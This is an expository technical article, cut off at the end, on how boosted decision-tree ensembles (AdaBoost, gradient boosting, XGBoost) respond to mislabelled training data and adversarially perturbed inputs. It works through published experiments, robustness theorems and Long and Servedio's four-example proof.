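# Robustness of boosted tree ensembles to label noise and adversarial inputs

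## Boosted trees, wrong labels and altered inputs

Boosting is a machine learning method that builds an accurate classifier by adding up many simple, inaccurate ones, usually small decision trees, with each new one fitted to correct the errors of the sum so far. It grew out of a question Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant posed in the 1980s about whether a learning procedure that does slightly better than guessing can be turned into one of any desired accuracy. According to *The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning* (Schapire, 2001), Schapire gave the first provable answer in 1989, and AdaBoost, introduced in 1995, removed many of the practical difficulties.

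Boosted trees have since become a standard tool. Chen and Guestrin (2016) report in *XGBoost* that 17 of the 29 winning solutions published on the blog of the competition site Kaggle in 2015 used XGBoost, their open-source boosting system. Deep neural networks, the next most popular method, appeared in 11. Malware classification was among the problems the winning entries addressed, and malware authors have an incentive to look for inputs that such a classifier gets wrong.

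Errors can enter during training or afterwards. Some of the training labels may be wrong, so the booster learns from false examples and produces a different classifier. Even if training goes well, someone can later alter an input so that the classifier misclassifies it. The two problems concern the same algorithms but have separate mathematics and largely separate literatures.

### Trees and their sums

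A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input. Each test compares one feature with a threshold, for instance whether an email contains at least five links, and the result determines which test comes next. The sequence ends at a leaf, which holds a score. A stump is a tree with one test and two leaves.

For a problem with two classes, labelled +1 and -1, the ensemble adds the scores of its trees,

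F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_T(x),

and the sign of F(x) is the prediction. Suppose that +1 stands for spam and that three stumps give an email +0.8 for its links, -0.3 for a known sender and +0.1 for its length. The sum is +0.6, and the email goes to the spam folder. Each tree returns one of a few fixed numbers, so F is constant over box-shaped regions of the input space and jumps where an input crosses a threshold.

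### AdaBoost

AdaBoost keeps a weight for every training example. With n examples, each weight starts at 1/n. Every round then has three steps:

1. Fit a base classifier f, which answers +1 or -1, to the weighted examples. The total weight of the examples that f gets wrong is its weighted error, e.
2. Give f the vote α = ½ ln((1-e)/e).
3. Multiply the weight of every misclassified example by exp(α) and of every other example by exp(-α), then divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.

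The final score F(x) is the sum of the base classifiers' predictions, each multiplied by that classifier's vote. A base classifier with error e = ½ is no better than chance and gets a vote of zero. The vote is 0.69 at e = 0.2 and 2.30 at e = 0.01. An error above ½ produces a negative vote, which reverses the classifier's predictions.

Suppose a stump misclassifies two of ten examples that each weigh 0.1. Then e = 0.2 and exp(α) = 2, so the weights of the two misclassified examples double to 0.2 and those of the other eight fall to 0.05. Each group now totals 0.4. Dividing by the sum, 0.8, gives each misclassified example a weight of 0.25 and each of the others 0.0625.

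AdaBoost's choice of α always produces this even split. Before the division, the misclassified examples total e × exp(α) and the rest total (1-e) × exp(-α), and with this α both products equal √(e(1-e)). The misclassified examples therefore hold exactly half the weight after every update. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2000) express the same fact in *Additive Logistic Regression* by noting that the most recent base classifier has an error of 50% on the new weights. It now does no better than chance, so the next round needs a different classifier. The lower a base classifier's error, the more sharply the update raises the weight of each example it misclassifies, and some of those examples may count as misclassified only because their labels are wrong.

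(Readers who go to that paper will find the vote printed as ln((1-e)/e), twice the value above, with a weight update that raises only the misclassified examples. The resulting classifier is identical, since doubling every vote leaves the sign of the sum alone and the division takes care of the weights.)

AdaBoost also guarantees that the share of training examples the ensemble gets wrong is at most the product, over all rounds, of 2√(e(1-e)), where e is the base classifier's weighted error in that round. If every base classifier has a weighted error of 0.4, which is a modest requirement, each factor is 0.98, and after 500 rounds the product is below 1 in 10,000. An ensemble trained on 10,000 examples then fits every one. Schapire gives this bound for arbitrary training examples, so it holds even when some labels are wrong. As long as the base classifiers keep beating chance on the reweighted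 data, AdaBoost will fit the wrong labels along with the right ones.

### The loss that AdaBoost minimises

The margin of an example is its label times the ensemble's score, yF(x). It is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong, and its size shows how lopsided the vote was. Schapire and some other authors divide it by the sum of the absolute values of the votes to get a number between -1 and +1. Here, "margin" means the undivided product unless it is called "normalised".

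Step 3 of the algorithm multiplies an example's weight by exp(-αyf(x)) in each round. Over many rounds the exponents add up, so the weight becomes proportional to exp(-yF(x)), the exponential of minus the margin. The average of this quantity over the training set is the exponential loss, which AdaBoost reduces by coordinate descent, a standard optimisation method. *The Rate of Convergence of AdaBoost* (Mukherjee, Rudin and Schapire, 2011) works through this equivalence. Each possible base classifier has one adjustable number, its total vote. In each round, coordinate descent picks the number along which the loss falls most steeply and moves it until the loss stops falling.

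For a base classifier f with weighted error e, the slope of the loss at the starting point is proportional to -(1-2e). The steepest descent thus belongs to the classifier with the smallest error, as in step 1 (or with an error so far above ½ that its reverse is better still). As α grows, the loss is proportional to

(1-e) exp(-α) + e exp(α),

and setting the derivative to zero gives (1-e) exp(-α) = e exp(α). Solving for α yields AdaBoost's vote. The equation is also the half-weight fact over again, with the correctly classified examples on the left and the misclassified ones on the right. One round multiplies the loss by 2√(e(1-e)), which is where the guarantee on training error comes from, since exp(-yF(x)) is at least 1 for every example that the ensemble gets wrong.

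Boosting can also use losses other than the exponential. Friedman and colleagues proposed LogitBoost, which minimises the logistic loss that statisticians use for estimating probabilities. In one common scaling, this loss is ln(1 + exp(-yF(x))), and an example's weight is 1/(1 + exp(yF(x))), which never exceeds 1. An example that the ensemble gets badly wrong, with a margin of -5, has 148 times the weight of an example with margin 0 under the exponential loss, but not quite twice the weight under the logistic loss. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, treat both losses as convex potentials, which are convex functions that decrease as the margin grows.

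### Gradient-boosted trees

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, generalised the scheme into gradient boosting. For each training example, the booster computes the derivative of the loss with respect to the current score. It then fits the next tree to the negatives of these derivatives, so that the tree approximates the direction in which the scores should move to reduce the loss. The method works with any differentiable loss, and the labels need not be classes.

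XGBoost adds the second derivative. Write g and h for the first and second derivatives of the loss at an example's current score. Chen and Guestrin approximate the effect of a new tree f on the total loss by the sum of g f(x) + ½h f(x)² over the examples, plus a penalty on the number of leaves and on the squares of their scores. For a leaf whose examples have derivatives that sum to G and H, the best score is

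w = -G/(H + λ),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty on large scores. To choose a split, XGBoost compares the leaf before and after it. The gain from dividing a leaf into a left and a right part is

½ [G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) - G²/(H + λ)] - γ,

with γ as a fixed charge for the extra leaf. The exact version of the algorithm sorts the examples by each feature in turn and tries every possible threshold; a faster version tries only a selection of percentiles.

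Wrong labels can shrink a leaf's score. With the logistic loss and all scores at zero, a positive example has g = -½, a negative one has g = +½, and both have h = ¼. A leaf with eight positive examples has G = -4 and H = 2, so with λ = 1 its score is 1.33. Flipping two of the eight labels changes G to -2 and leaves H the same, so the score halves to 0.67 but still favors the correct class.

Boosting usually scales down each new tree's predictions before adding them to the sum, so that later trees can still correct them. This is called shrinkage. Chen and Guestrin write the scaling factor as η, which the literature on label noise uses for something else. LightGBM, the other widely used system, also fits its trees to negative gradients and differs mainly in how it saves computing time.

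### Kinds of wrong labels

Theorists distinguish models of label noise by how tightly they restrict the errors. The mildest is random classification noise, which Long and Servedio describe as a model of benign noise. Each label flips independently with the same probability η, which must be below ½ because at ½ the labels carry no information. At η = 0.1, a training set of 1,000 examples will have about 100 wrong labels.

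Real labeling errors tend to follow a pattern. A person who labels bank transactions as honest or fraudulent will make more mistakes on the doubtful ones. Massart noise allows for such instance-dependent errors by letting an adversary choose the probability η(x) of flipping the label of each input x. This probability can be zero but cannot exceed a limit η below ½. The learner does not know which regions the noise affects.

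Malicious noise can corrupt inputs as well as labels, so the name "label noise" is a little too narrow for it. With probability η, an adversary replaces a training example with any input and any label. An attacker who slips made-up files into a malware detector's training data fits this model.

Each model includes the milder ones as special cases. Massart noise with a constant η(x) is random classification noise, and a malicious adversary can reproduce either by drawing inputs from the true distribution and flipping some of their labels. A proof that an algorithm withstands malicious noise at a given rate therefore covers the milder kinds at that rate. Proofs of failure are strongest for random noise, because the failure carries over to the harsher models.

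Errors in the test labels also complicate experiments. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, a perfect classifier scores about 90%, so one cannot directly compare accuracy on noisy test labels with accuracy on clean ones.

### Altered inputs

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input that the trained classifier gets right until the classifier gets it wrong, without altering the training data. Without a limit on the change, the attacker could easily succeed by replacing the input with a genuine member of the other class, so a study of evasion has to specify how to measure a change and how large it may be.

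Four measures of the size of a change to an input are common. L0 counts the features that change, L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, L2 is the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs, and L∞ is the largest change to any single feature. For example, if a classifier has two features, both on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker might alter the input (0.50, 0.20) by shifting both features a little or only the second one.

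| Altered input | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.53, 0.16) | 2 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| (0.50, 0.25) | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The two changes are equally large under L2, but the first is smaller under L∞ and the second is smaller under L0 and L1. L0 is suitable when an attacker can change a few features by any amount, and L∞ is suitable when every measurement may have a small error.

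The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. In *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) start from the smallest change δ that brings the margin of an input x to zero or below while keeping x + δ inside the permitted range of the features. Robust error is the share of test inputs for which this change is no larger than ε. An input that the classifier already gets wrong needs no change and counts as an error at every budget, so robust error is never lower than ordinary test error.

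Computing the smallest change exactly often takes a lot of computation, so many studies only give lower and upper bounds on the robust error. A successful attack proves that an input is vulnerable, and a certificate proves that no change within the budget alters the prediction. Suppose a classifier gets 50 of 1,000 test inputs wrong, an attack flips another 150, and certificates cover 700 of the inputs it gets right. The robust error is then between 20% and 30%, because the remaining 100 inputs are undecided. These bounds are meaningful only for a stated norm, budget and feature scale.

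### Two meanings of "robust"

Researchers use "robust" to describe resistance to both flawed training data and altered inputs. Friedman was referring to flaws in the data when he called gradient boosting of regression trees "highly robust" and recommended it for "less than clean data". Andriushchenko and Hein note that earlier work on "robust boosting" dealt with outliers or large margins, whereas they mean resistance to altered inputs. It is clearer to call a learner noise-tolerant if it stays accurate when training labels are wrong, and to reserve "robust" for classifiers that stay accurate when inputs are altered. Several algorithms for noisy labels nevertheless have "robust" in their names.

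Boosting tends to raise the margins of the training examples, but a large margin in a tree ensemble does not mean that an input is far from the point where the prediction flips. The margin measures the size of the score, whereas an attacker changes the input. For a linear classifier, dividing the margin by the length of the weight vector gives the distance to that point, but this conversion does not work for trees.

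A single stump shows that an example's margin does not determine its distance from the decision boundary. Suppose the score is +10 when a feature is at least 0.5 and -10 when it is less. A positive example at 0.501 has a margin of 10, but a change of just over 0.001 flips its prediction. Multiplying all the scores by ten raises the margin to 100 and leaves the distance unchanged. Normalising the margin does not reveal how close the example is to the boundary either, since the normalised margin is already 1, the highest possible value. Conversely, a stump with the same threshold and scores of ±0.01 gives a positive example at 0.9 a margin of only 0.01, although its distance is 0.4.

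The training loss does not correct this. If the nearest negative example lies at 0.2, every threshold between 0.2 and 0.501 classifies both examples correctly with the same scores, and so gives the same loss. A threshold at 0.35 would leave the positive example 0.151 away from the boundary instead of 0.001. Some implementations would get this case right because they place thresholds midway between neighbouring values, but this is a convention that the loss does not require. Andriushchenko and Hein plot ordinary boosted stumps and trees on small two-dimensional data sets, where the models classify every training point correctly but the decision boundary passes very close to some of the points. Their own training method also classifies every point correctly and keeps the boundary well away from the points.

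## AdaBoost on mislabelled data

If one of ten training examples is mislabelled, each example starts with a weight of 0.1, and the first stump learns the true pattern, then the stump misclassifies only the mislabelled example and its weighted error is e = 0.1. AdaBoost's update always gives the misclassified examples half of the total weight, so the mislabelled example's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.5 in a single round, while the other nine drop to 0.056 each.

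Any second stump that disagrees with the wrong label now has an error of at least 0.5, however well it does on the other nine examples, so it cannot get a positive vote. A stump that agrees with the wrong label can misclassify some correctly labelled examples and still get a positive vote, since each adds only 0.056 to its error. If it misclassifies two of them, its error is 0.11 and its vote is 1.04, compared with 1.10 for the first stump, which was right about all ten.

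In each round, AdaBoost multiplies the weight of every example the base classifier misclassifies by 1/(2e), where e is the classifier's weighted error, and the weight of every other example by 1/(2(1-e)). With 100 equally weighted examples and e = 0.3 in every round, an example misclassified five times in a row grows in weight from 0.01 to about 0.13. An example classified correctly all five times shrinks to 0.0019, a 69th of that weight. No example can be misclassified more than seven times in a row from the start, because its weight would then be 0.36, and a classifier with a weighted error of 0.3 cannot misclassify it. The weight grows faster when the base classifiers are more accurate. Five misclassifications multiply it by 13 at e = 0.3, but by only 1.7 at e = 0.45.

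### Bagging, boosting and randomised trees

AdaBoost's update treats a mislabelled example the same way as a correctly labelled but difficult one. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Experiments with a New Boosting Algorithm*, give the focus on hard examples as one reason boosting works. They compared boosting with bagging, Leo Breiman's method of training each classifier on a random sample drawn with replacement from the training set and letting the classifiers vote. On 27 benchmark problems, boosting was clearly better with simple base classifiers and slightly better with C4.5, a standard program for growing decision trees. Maclin and Opitz (1997), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Bagging and Boosting*, also found that boosting usually gave the better ensemble, but that it was more susceptible to noise. Long and Servedio cite both papers, along with a larger experiment by Thomas Dietterich, for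 the observation that AdaBoost can do badly on noisy data.

Dietterich (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, compared bagging, AdaBoost and randomisation on 33 data sets from the public UCI machine learning repository, using C4.5 to grow all the trees. Randomisation chooses each split at random from the 20 best at that node. Bagging and randomisation used 200 trees each. AdaBoost used at most 100, and stopped sooner if a tree's weighted error went above 0.5 or the tree fitted every training example.

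On the original data, AdaBoost performed best. It was significantly more accurate than a single C4.5 tree on 17 data sets and never significantly worse. It beat bagging on eight data sets and lost on one, and beat the randomised trees on seven and lost on one, with ties on the rest.

Dietterich then added noise to nine of the data sets. For a noise rate of 20%, he picked 20% of the examples at random and gave each an incorrect label. The table gives AdaBoost's wins, losses and ties, in that order.

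| Labels made wrong | Against a single tree | Against bagging | Against randomised trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6–0–3 | 5–0–4 | 6–1–2 |
| 5% | 3–3–3 | 1–5–3 | 2–3–4 |
| 10% | 2–3–4 | 1–6–2 | 1–5–3 |
| 20% | 3–6–0 | 0–6–3 | 0–5–4 |

At 5% label noise, bagging already outperformed AdaBoost. At 20%, a single tree was more accurate than AdaBoost on six of the nine data sets, while bagging beat the single tree on seven and never lost to it.

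To see whether the weights were responsible, Dietterich tracked them on one data set, called "sick", after corrupting 560 of its 2,800 training labels. The corrupted fifth soon held half of the total weight and kept it, so an average corrupted example weighed four times as much as an average clean one. The update would assign the same share after a round in which a tree misclassified all the corrupted examples and no others. The trees grown on these weights had error rates near 45% on the test data, close to guessing, and any two of them agreed little more often than chance.

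Noise affected bagging differently. It made the bagged trees more varied, and varied errors tend to cancel in a vote. Dietterich attributed this added variety to sampling with replacement, which leaves out 36.8% of the training examples on average, so each tree avoids some of the wrong labels. The randomised trees are trained on every wrong label, and noise did not make them more varied. He regarded this explanation of bagging as an untested hypothesis.

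The experiment has some weaknesses. Dietterich added the noise before he split the data, so the test labels were wrong as often as the training labels. With two classes and a noise rate of 20%, the measured error is then 0.2 plus 0.6 times the true error, which shrinks the differences between methods but keeps their order. He also chose the nine data sets because at least one pair of ensembles had differed significantly on each of them without noise. Most of those differences favoured AdaBoost, so it might have done somewhat less well if the noise-free experiment had been repeated. That could hardly explain a change from five wins and no losses against bagging to no wins and six losses. But the counts don't show how large the differences were, and Dietterich warns that the significance test he used for most of the data sets finds differences too often.

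According to Long and Servedio, AdaBoost's poor performance on noisy data is usually blamed on its exponential weighting, which gives noisy examples too much weight. This explanation motivated boosters with gentler or capped weights, but Long and Servedio proved that random label noise can still cause any convex potential booster to fail.

### Fitting every label and still predicting well

A classifier can reproduce a wrong label without making mistakes anywhere else. Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers*, argue that AdaBoost does something close to this with large trees and many rounds. An interpolating classifier fits every training label, right or wrong. The paper compares AdaBoost with random forests, which grow each tree on a random sample of the examples, choose each split from a random subset of the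 features, and give each tree one vote.

Their argument starts with an example in which twenty training points lie in a square, no two in the same row or column of a 20 by 20 grid. Everywhere in the square the label is +1 with probability 0.75, so the best possible rule, the Bayes rule, is to answer +1 throughout. Five of the points are labelled -1. If tree thresholds lie midway between neighbouring values, a boosted ensemble gives one answer per grid cell. The least damaging way to fit all twenty labels is to answer -1 in only five of the 400 cells, or 1.25% of the square. With n points in d dimensions, this share is (1-p)n/nᵈ, where p is the probability of the majority label. For two or more dimensions it goes to zero as n grows, so a classifier can fit every wrong label and still approach the best possible accuracy.

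Boosted stumps cannot fit isolated -1 points without also misclassifying other cells. Each stump tests one feature, so the score of a cell is a column score s plus a row score t. Fitting two -1 points in different rows and columns requires s₁ + t₁ < 0 and s₂ + t₂ < 0. The two cells where the column of one point crosses the row of the other have scores s₁ + t₂ and s₂ + t₁. These add up to the same negative total, so at least one of the two cells is also classified as -1. Five such points form ten pairs, so at least ten further cells are wrong, making at least 15 instead of five. More data does not help. *Evidence Contrary to the Statistical View of Boosting* (Mease and Wyner, 2008) gives a lower bound of (1-p)ᵈ(1-1/d)ᵈ on the disagreement between boosted stumps and the Bayes rule in this setting, and the bound holds for any number of examples.

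Wyner and colleagues tested the idea in simulations with trees up to eight splits deep, which can have 256 leaves. The first simulation used 400 points in a square and had no pattern to learn; 80 of the points had the minority label. After 100 rounds, AdaBoost matched the Bayes rule on 87% of the area, compared with 94% for a random forest of 500 trees and 79% for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point. The second simulation had a real pattern, a circle inside the square, but labels were wrong 10% of the time, so no classifier could have an expected error below 10%. The error was about 13% for both AdaBoost and the random forest, 18% for a single pruned tree and 20% for the nearest-neighbour classifier.

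Their most striking result comes from 20 dimensions and 5,000 training points, 1,000 of them mislabelled, again with no pattern. On 10,000 fresh points, AdaBoost's disagreement with the Bayes rule rose to 14.3% after nine rounds, then fell to 1.75% by round 100 and 0.08% by round 1,000. AdaBoost fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, by round 100 and still did at round 1,000. The random forest differed from the Bayes rule on a single point.

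To explain why extra rounds can help after AdaBoost fits every training label, Wyner and colleagues split the 1,000 rounds into ten blocks of 100 and treated the sum over each block as a separate classifier. Each block fits every training label but makes stray errors in different places near the mislabelled points. Adding the blocks together cancels many of these errors, much as voting does in a random forest. In a five-dimensional simulation with 400 examples and 20% label noise, the correlation between the errors of such blocks averaged 0.49 for AdaBoost, 0.81 for a random forest and 0.92 for bagged trees.

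The five-dimensional case was harder because it combined noise with a diagonal boundary, which trees can only approximate in steps. AdaBoost fitted all the training labels within ten rounds. Over 200 repetitions, its disagreement with the Bayes rule averaged 19% at that stage and 15% after 100 rounds, whereas agreement in 20 dimensions was nearly perfect. In a single run of 250 rounds, stumps disagreed with the Bayes rule on 141 of 1,000 test points and the deep trees on 116, although the stumps never fitted the training set completely. The stumps performed best after about 25 rounds and then got worse.

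The effects were smaller on real data. When classifying 5,404 vowel recordings as nasal or oral, AdaBoost with deep trees had a test error of 9.0% and a random forest 9.4%. Flipping 100 training labels, under 3% of the training set, raised these to 10.2% and 10.0%. The nearest-neighbour classifier's error rose from 10.5% to 12.6%. Wyner and colleagues also sampled points near two of the flipped examples. As boosting went on, AdaBoost classified a larger share of these points correctly, but it still gave the flipped examples their wrong labels.

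For five more data sets, 5% of the training labels were flipped, and the rise in test error, in percentage points, was averaged over 50 random splits.

| Data set | Nearest neighbour | Random forest | AdaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haberman | 1.55 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Breast cancer | 2.29 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| German credit | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Pima | 1.75 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Voting | 2.71 | 0.30 | 1.63 |

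Wyner and colleagues conclude that AdaBoost is "relatively immune" to added label noise. Its test error rose least on the Haberman data, but that is weak support for their conclusion because AdaBoost already misclassified 34% of the test cases without added noise.

### How far the two sets of experiments disagree

Tree depth does not explain the contrast with Dietterich's results. His C4.5 trees had no fixed depth limit, and pruning them made no significant difference to AdaBoost on any of the 33 data sets. Wyner and colleagues capped their trees at eight splits, so their trees were, if anything, more restricted than his. Depth matters for the comparison with stumps, which Dietterich did not use.

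The number of rounds may matter more. Dietterich stopped at 100, and in the 20-dimensional simulation nine tenths of the disagreement present at round 100 had disappeared by round 1,000. He found 40 rounds sufficient for most of his data sets, which suggests that he was not stopping too early, but he reports that check for the main comparison on the original labels, not for the noisy versions. His trees also performed close to chance on the noisy data, and averaging more of them would help only if they made different errors.

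The studies also used different noise rates. Wyner and colleagues went up to 20% only in simulations, and in two of those the only thing to learn was that one label is more common. On real data they stayed at 5% or below. At 5%, AdaBoost's results against randomised trees in Dietterich's study were also mixed, with two wins, three losses and four ties. The five data sets in the second table were similarly split. AdaBoost lost less accuracy than the random forest on three and more on two.

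The two papers also use different baselines. Dietterich tested whether AdaBoost keeps its lead over bagging, while Wyner and colleagues mostly compared it with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which is notoriously sensitive to single wrong labels. Where their experiments include random forests, the forest does better than AdaBoost in the first simulation, slightly better in 20 dimensions, and equally well on the circle. On the vowel data, AdaBoost does better than the forest at first but worse once labels are flipped, because its error rises by 1.2 points and the forest's by 0.6. Dietterich found the same reversal on a larger scale.

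Both papers are probably right, but about different things. AdaBoost with large trees confines much of the damage from a wrong label to nearby points, so fitting the training set perfectly doesn't prove that it has failed. It still tends to lose more accuracy under heavy noise than methods that don't reweight the training examples. Neither paper ran the direct test, which would be 1,000 rounds of AdaBoost on real data with 20% of the labels wrong.

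### A wrong label within reach

Errors close to mislabelled points do little harm only if inputs arrive at random. In the 20-dimensional simulation, Wyner and colleagues placed a test point at a distance of 0.1 from each of the 1,000 mislabelled points, in a random direction. The nearest-neighbour classifier got all of these test points wrong, while AdaBoost got fewer wrong as the rounds went on, which they take as evidence that the damage shrinks. But an attacker would choose the direction. With an L2 budget of 0.1, the attacker can move any of these test points onto the mislabelled training point next to it, where AdaBoost gives the wrong answer because it fits every training label. The robust error on this test set is therefore 100% at that budget, even if the ordinary error falls to zero.

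The first simulation has 80 mislabelled points in a square. Suppose that each wrong label causes an error only at the point itself, so that the ordinary test error is zero. With an L∞ budget of 0.05, an attacker can reach the point from anywhere in a surrounding square with sides of 0.1, which is 1% of the total area. Eighty such squares scattered at random overlap a good deal but still cover about half of the area, so an attacker could cause errors on about half of all inputs despite the zero test error.

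Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, turned this observation into a theorem. Written with a perturbation budget ε, it makes these assumptions:

- There are k balls of radius ε/2, possibly overlapping, that together contain at least a share c₁ of the inputs.
- Each ball contains at least a share c₂/k of the inputs, where c₂ is positive and no larger than c₁.
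- All the inputs in a ball belong to the same class.
- The training set has m independent examples, whose labels flip independently with probability η, and the classifier fits every one of the resulting labels.

If m is at least (k/(ηc₂)) ln(k/δ), then with probability at least 1-δ the robust error at budget ε is c₁ or more.

A training example lands in a given ball and has a flipped label with probability at least ηc₂/k. The chance that this never happens in m draws is at most exp(-mηc₂/k), which is at most δ/k for the stated m. Summing over the k balls, the chance that at least one ball lacks a mislabelled example is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 - δ, every ball contains a training point that the classifier gets wrong. Any two points in a ball of radius ε/2 are at most ε apart, so the attacker can move any input in the ball onto that point.

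For example, suppose that all inputs fall into 50 separate clusters of equal size, each small enough to fit in one ball, and that 5% of the labels are wrong. With c₁ = c₂ = 1 and δ = 0.01, any classifier that fits all of its training examples, if there are about 8,500 or more, has a robust error of 100% with 99% probability, whatever its accuracy on unaltered inputs. Halving the noise rate only doubles the number of examples required. Collecting more data from the same source does not help either, because it adds more wrong labels to each cluster.

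The theorem makes no assumption about the type of classifier, so it covers boosted trees that fit every training label, such as AdaBoost with the deep trees of Wyner and colleagues. It gives no bound for their boosted stumps, which never reached zero training error, or for a gradient-boosted ensemble that stops before it has fitted all the labels. Such an ensemble may still have fitted some of the mislabelled points, and the argument then applies to each ball that contains one of those points. The attacker's task is also somewhat easier against trees than in the proof. Tree scores are constant over boxes, so the wrong answer normally extends to a box around the mislabelled point, and the attacker only has to enter that box.

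How far the result applies depends on whether real data fall into a modest number of dense, single-class balls. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, call these assumptions "extremely strong" and prove a version without them. Their version applies to any closed and bounded region C of the input space, where N is the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover C. If C holds a share μ of the inputs and m is at least (8N/(μη)) ln(2N/δ), every classifier that fits the noisy labels has a robust error of at least μ/4, again with probability 1-δ.

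The theorem requires a very large sample. For the square with 80 wrong labels and ε = 0.05, N is 400, and guaranteeing a robust error of 25% with δ = 0.05 takes about 155,000 examples. The bound is very loose here, since the simulation's 400 examples already put about half the square within an attacker's reach of a wrong label. N grows exponentially with the number of features. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that for MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images with 784 pixels each, the theorem would require more than 10⁷⁸⁴ examples for perturbations of up to 0.2. The 20-dimensional simulation has the same problem. If its 1,000 wrong labels affect only their own points, an attacker who may shift every feature by up to 0.1 can reach one of them from only about one input in a hundred billion.

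No better general bound is possible. Paleka and Sanyal describe a distribution on a high-dimensional sphere where the number of training examples can grow exponentially with the dimension, as 1.01ᵈ, and some classifier still fits all the noisy labels with a robust error close to zero. Whether a learner produces such a classifier depends on how it classifies the space between training points. Neural networks evidently do not produce one. Sanyal and colleagues trained networks, but no trees, on MNIST until they fitted all the labels, and the robust error rose with the noise rate far beyond what the theorem can explain.

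Later theory supports the connection between noise and evasion for other models. According to *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), fitting noise can make the risk from altered inputs grow very large, even when the true function is robust and the fitted one predicts well on ordinary inputs. The analysis depends on how steep the fitted function becomes. Because a tree ensemble jumps at its thresholds with or without noise, the result does not directly apply to tree ensembles.

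The harm also depends on the kind of labelling error. Paleka and Sanyal prove that uniformly random flips guarantee nearly as much robust error as an adversary who chooses which labels to corrupt, provided the data set and the budget are slightly larger. In their experiments, human labelling mistakes did less harm than random flips at the same rate, probably because people mislabel ambiguous cases. These tend to lie near the class boundary, where inputs are already easy to push across. Random flips also put wrong labels deep inside a class, among inputs that would otherwise be safe.

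## Long and Servedio's four-example proof

Wrong labels can harm a booster even when it doesn't fit them. Long and Servedio showed this in 2008 with a data set of four examples. Random label noise causes the booster to misclassify two of the four, although it minimises its loss exactly and its training data includes every possible input.

### The theorem

In Long and Servedio's definition, a convex potential is a function φ of the margin with these properties:

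- φ is convex, never increases and has a continuous derivative.
- The slope of φ at zero is negative, and φ(v) approaches zero as the margin v grows.

It follows that φ is never negative. The definition covers the exponential and logistic losses, as well as the loss of MadaBoost, a variant of AdaBoost by Carlos Domingo and Osamu Watanabe. The MadaBoost loss equals 1 - v for margins up to zero and exp(-v) above. Its slope never exceeds 1 in absolute value, so the weight of each example is bounded. The definition excludes the hinge loss of support vector machines, max(0, 1 - v), because it has a corner at v = 1.

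The theorem says that for every convex potential and every noise rate η between 0 and ½, there is a data set that some weighted sum of the base classifiers gets entirely right, but on which boosting with noisy labels fails. It covers three kinds of booster:

- **Full minimisation.** The votes with the lowest total loss misclassify half of the examples.
- **Early stopping.** Coordinate descent misclassifies half of the examples whatever the number of rounds.
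- **L1 regularisation.** If the absolute values of the votes may add up to at most C, the best permitted votes misclassify a share of the examples as close to half as one likes, for any C.

These errors are counted against the true labels. The data set may depend on the potential and the noise rate, and for L1 regularisation also on C. The 2008 paper covered only the round-by-round booster, and the 2010 version added the other two. Long and Servedio caution that published boosters sometimes differ from their idealised versions in details such as step size, so the theorem may not apply directly to all of them.

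### The four examples

Each example has two features, x₁ and x₂, which serve as the base classifiers. They return real numbers between -1 and 1 instead of only +1 or -1. If their votes are a and b, the score is F(x) = ax₁ + bx₂. All four examples have the true label +1, and γ is a small positive number.

| Example | Copies | Long and Servedio's name | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | large-margin example | a |
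| (γ, -γ) | 2 | penalizer | γ(a - b) |
| (γ, 5γ) | 1 | puller | γ(a + 5b) |

The sign of x₁ matches the label on all four examples, so any positive a with b = 0 gives a perfect classifier. The classifier mislabels the penalizers whenever b exceeds a.

The proof represents label noise by including each example with both labels, giving the true label a weight of 1 - η and the opposite label a weight of η. An example with score v then contributes (1-η)φ(v) + ηφ(-v) to the loss. For the exponential loss and η = 0.1, this is 0.9 exp(-v) + 0.1 exp(v), which has a minimum of 0.6 at v = ½ ln 9, or about 1.10.

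Let γ = 0.01, and suppose the booster uses only x₁. The best vote is then a = 1.14, which gives the large-margin example a score close to the ideal 1.10 but gives the other three only 0.011. Increasing a would raise those three scores very slowly, while the loss on the mislabelled copy of the large-margin example would grow as exp(a).

The booster can lower the loss further by giving x₂ a vote with weight b. Each unit of b adds 0.05 to the puller's score and subtracts 0.01 from each penalizer's. At first the loss has the same slope at all three points, so the puller's gain outweighs the penalizers' losses. As b increases, the slope flattens at the puller and steepens at the penalizers. The loss stops falling when five times the slope at the puller equals twice the slope at a penalizer, which happens at b = 10.4 (5 × 0.359 = 2 × 0.896). By then b is well above a, so the penalizers' scores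 are negative.

| Votes (a, b) | Large-margin example | Each penalizer | Puller | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.14, 0) | 1.14 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 3.57 |
| (1.13, 10.4) | 1.13 | -0.093 | 0.53 | 3.46 |
| (11, 10.4) | 11 | 0.006 | 0.63 | 5,990 |

The middle row gives the minimum loss, but its classifier gets half of the examples wrong. Raising a to 11 would correct both penalizers, but the loss on the mislabelled copy of the large-margin example would then be almost 6,000.

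Replacing the exponential loss with the logistic loss doesn't help. The best votes become about 2.32 and 18.8, and each penalizer scores -0.16. Even if only one label in a million is wrong, the best votes under the exponential loss are about 10.1 and 15.3, and each penalizer scores -0.05. With no wrong labels, the loss has no minimum, because scaling up a perfect classifier's votes always reduces it. Boosting then drives the loss towards zero and gets every example right.

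### Why every convex potential fails

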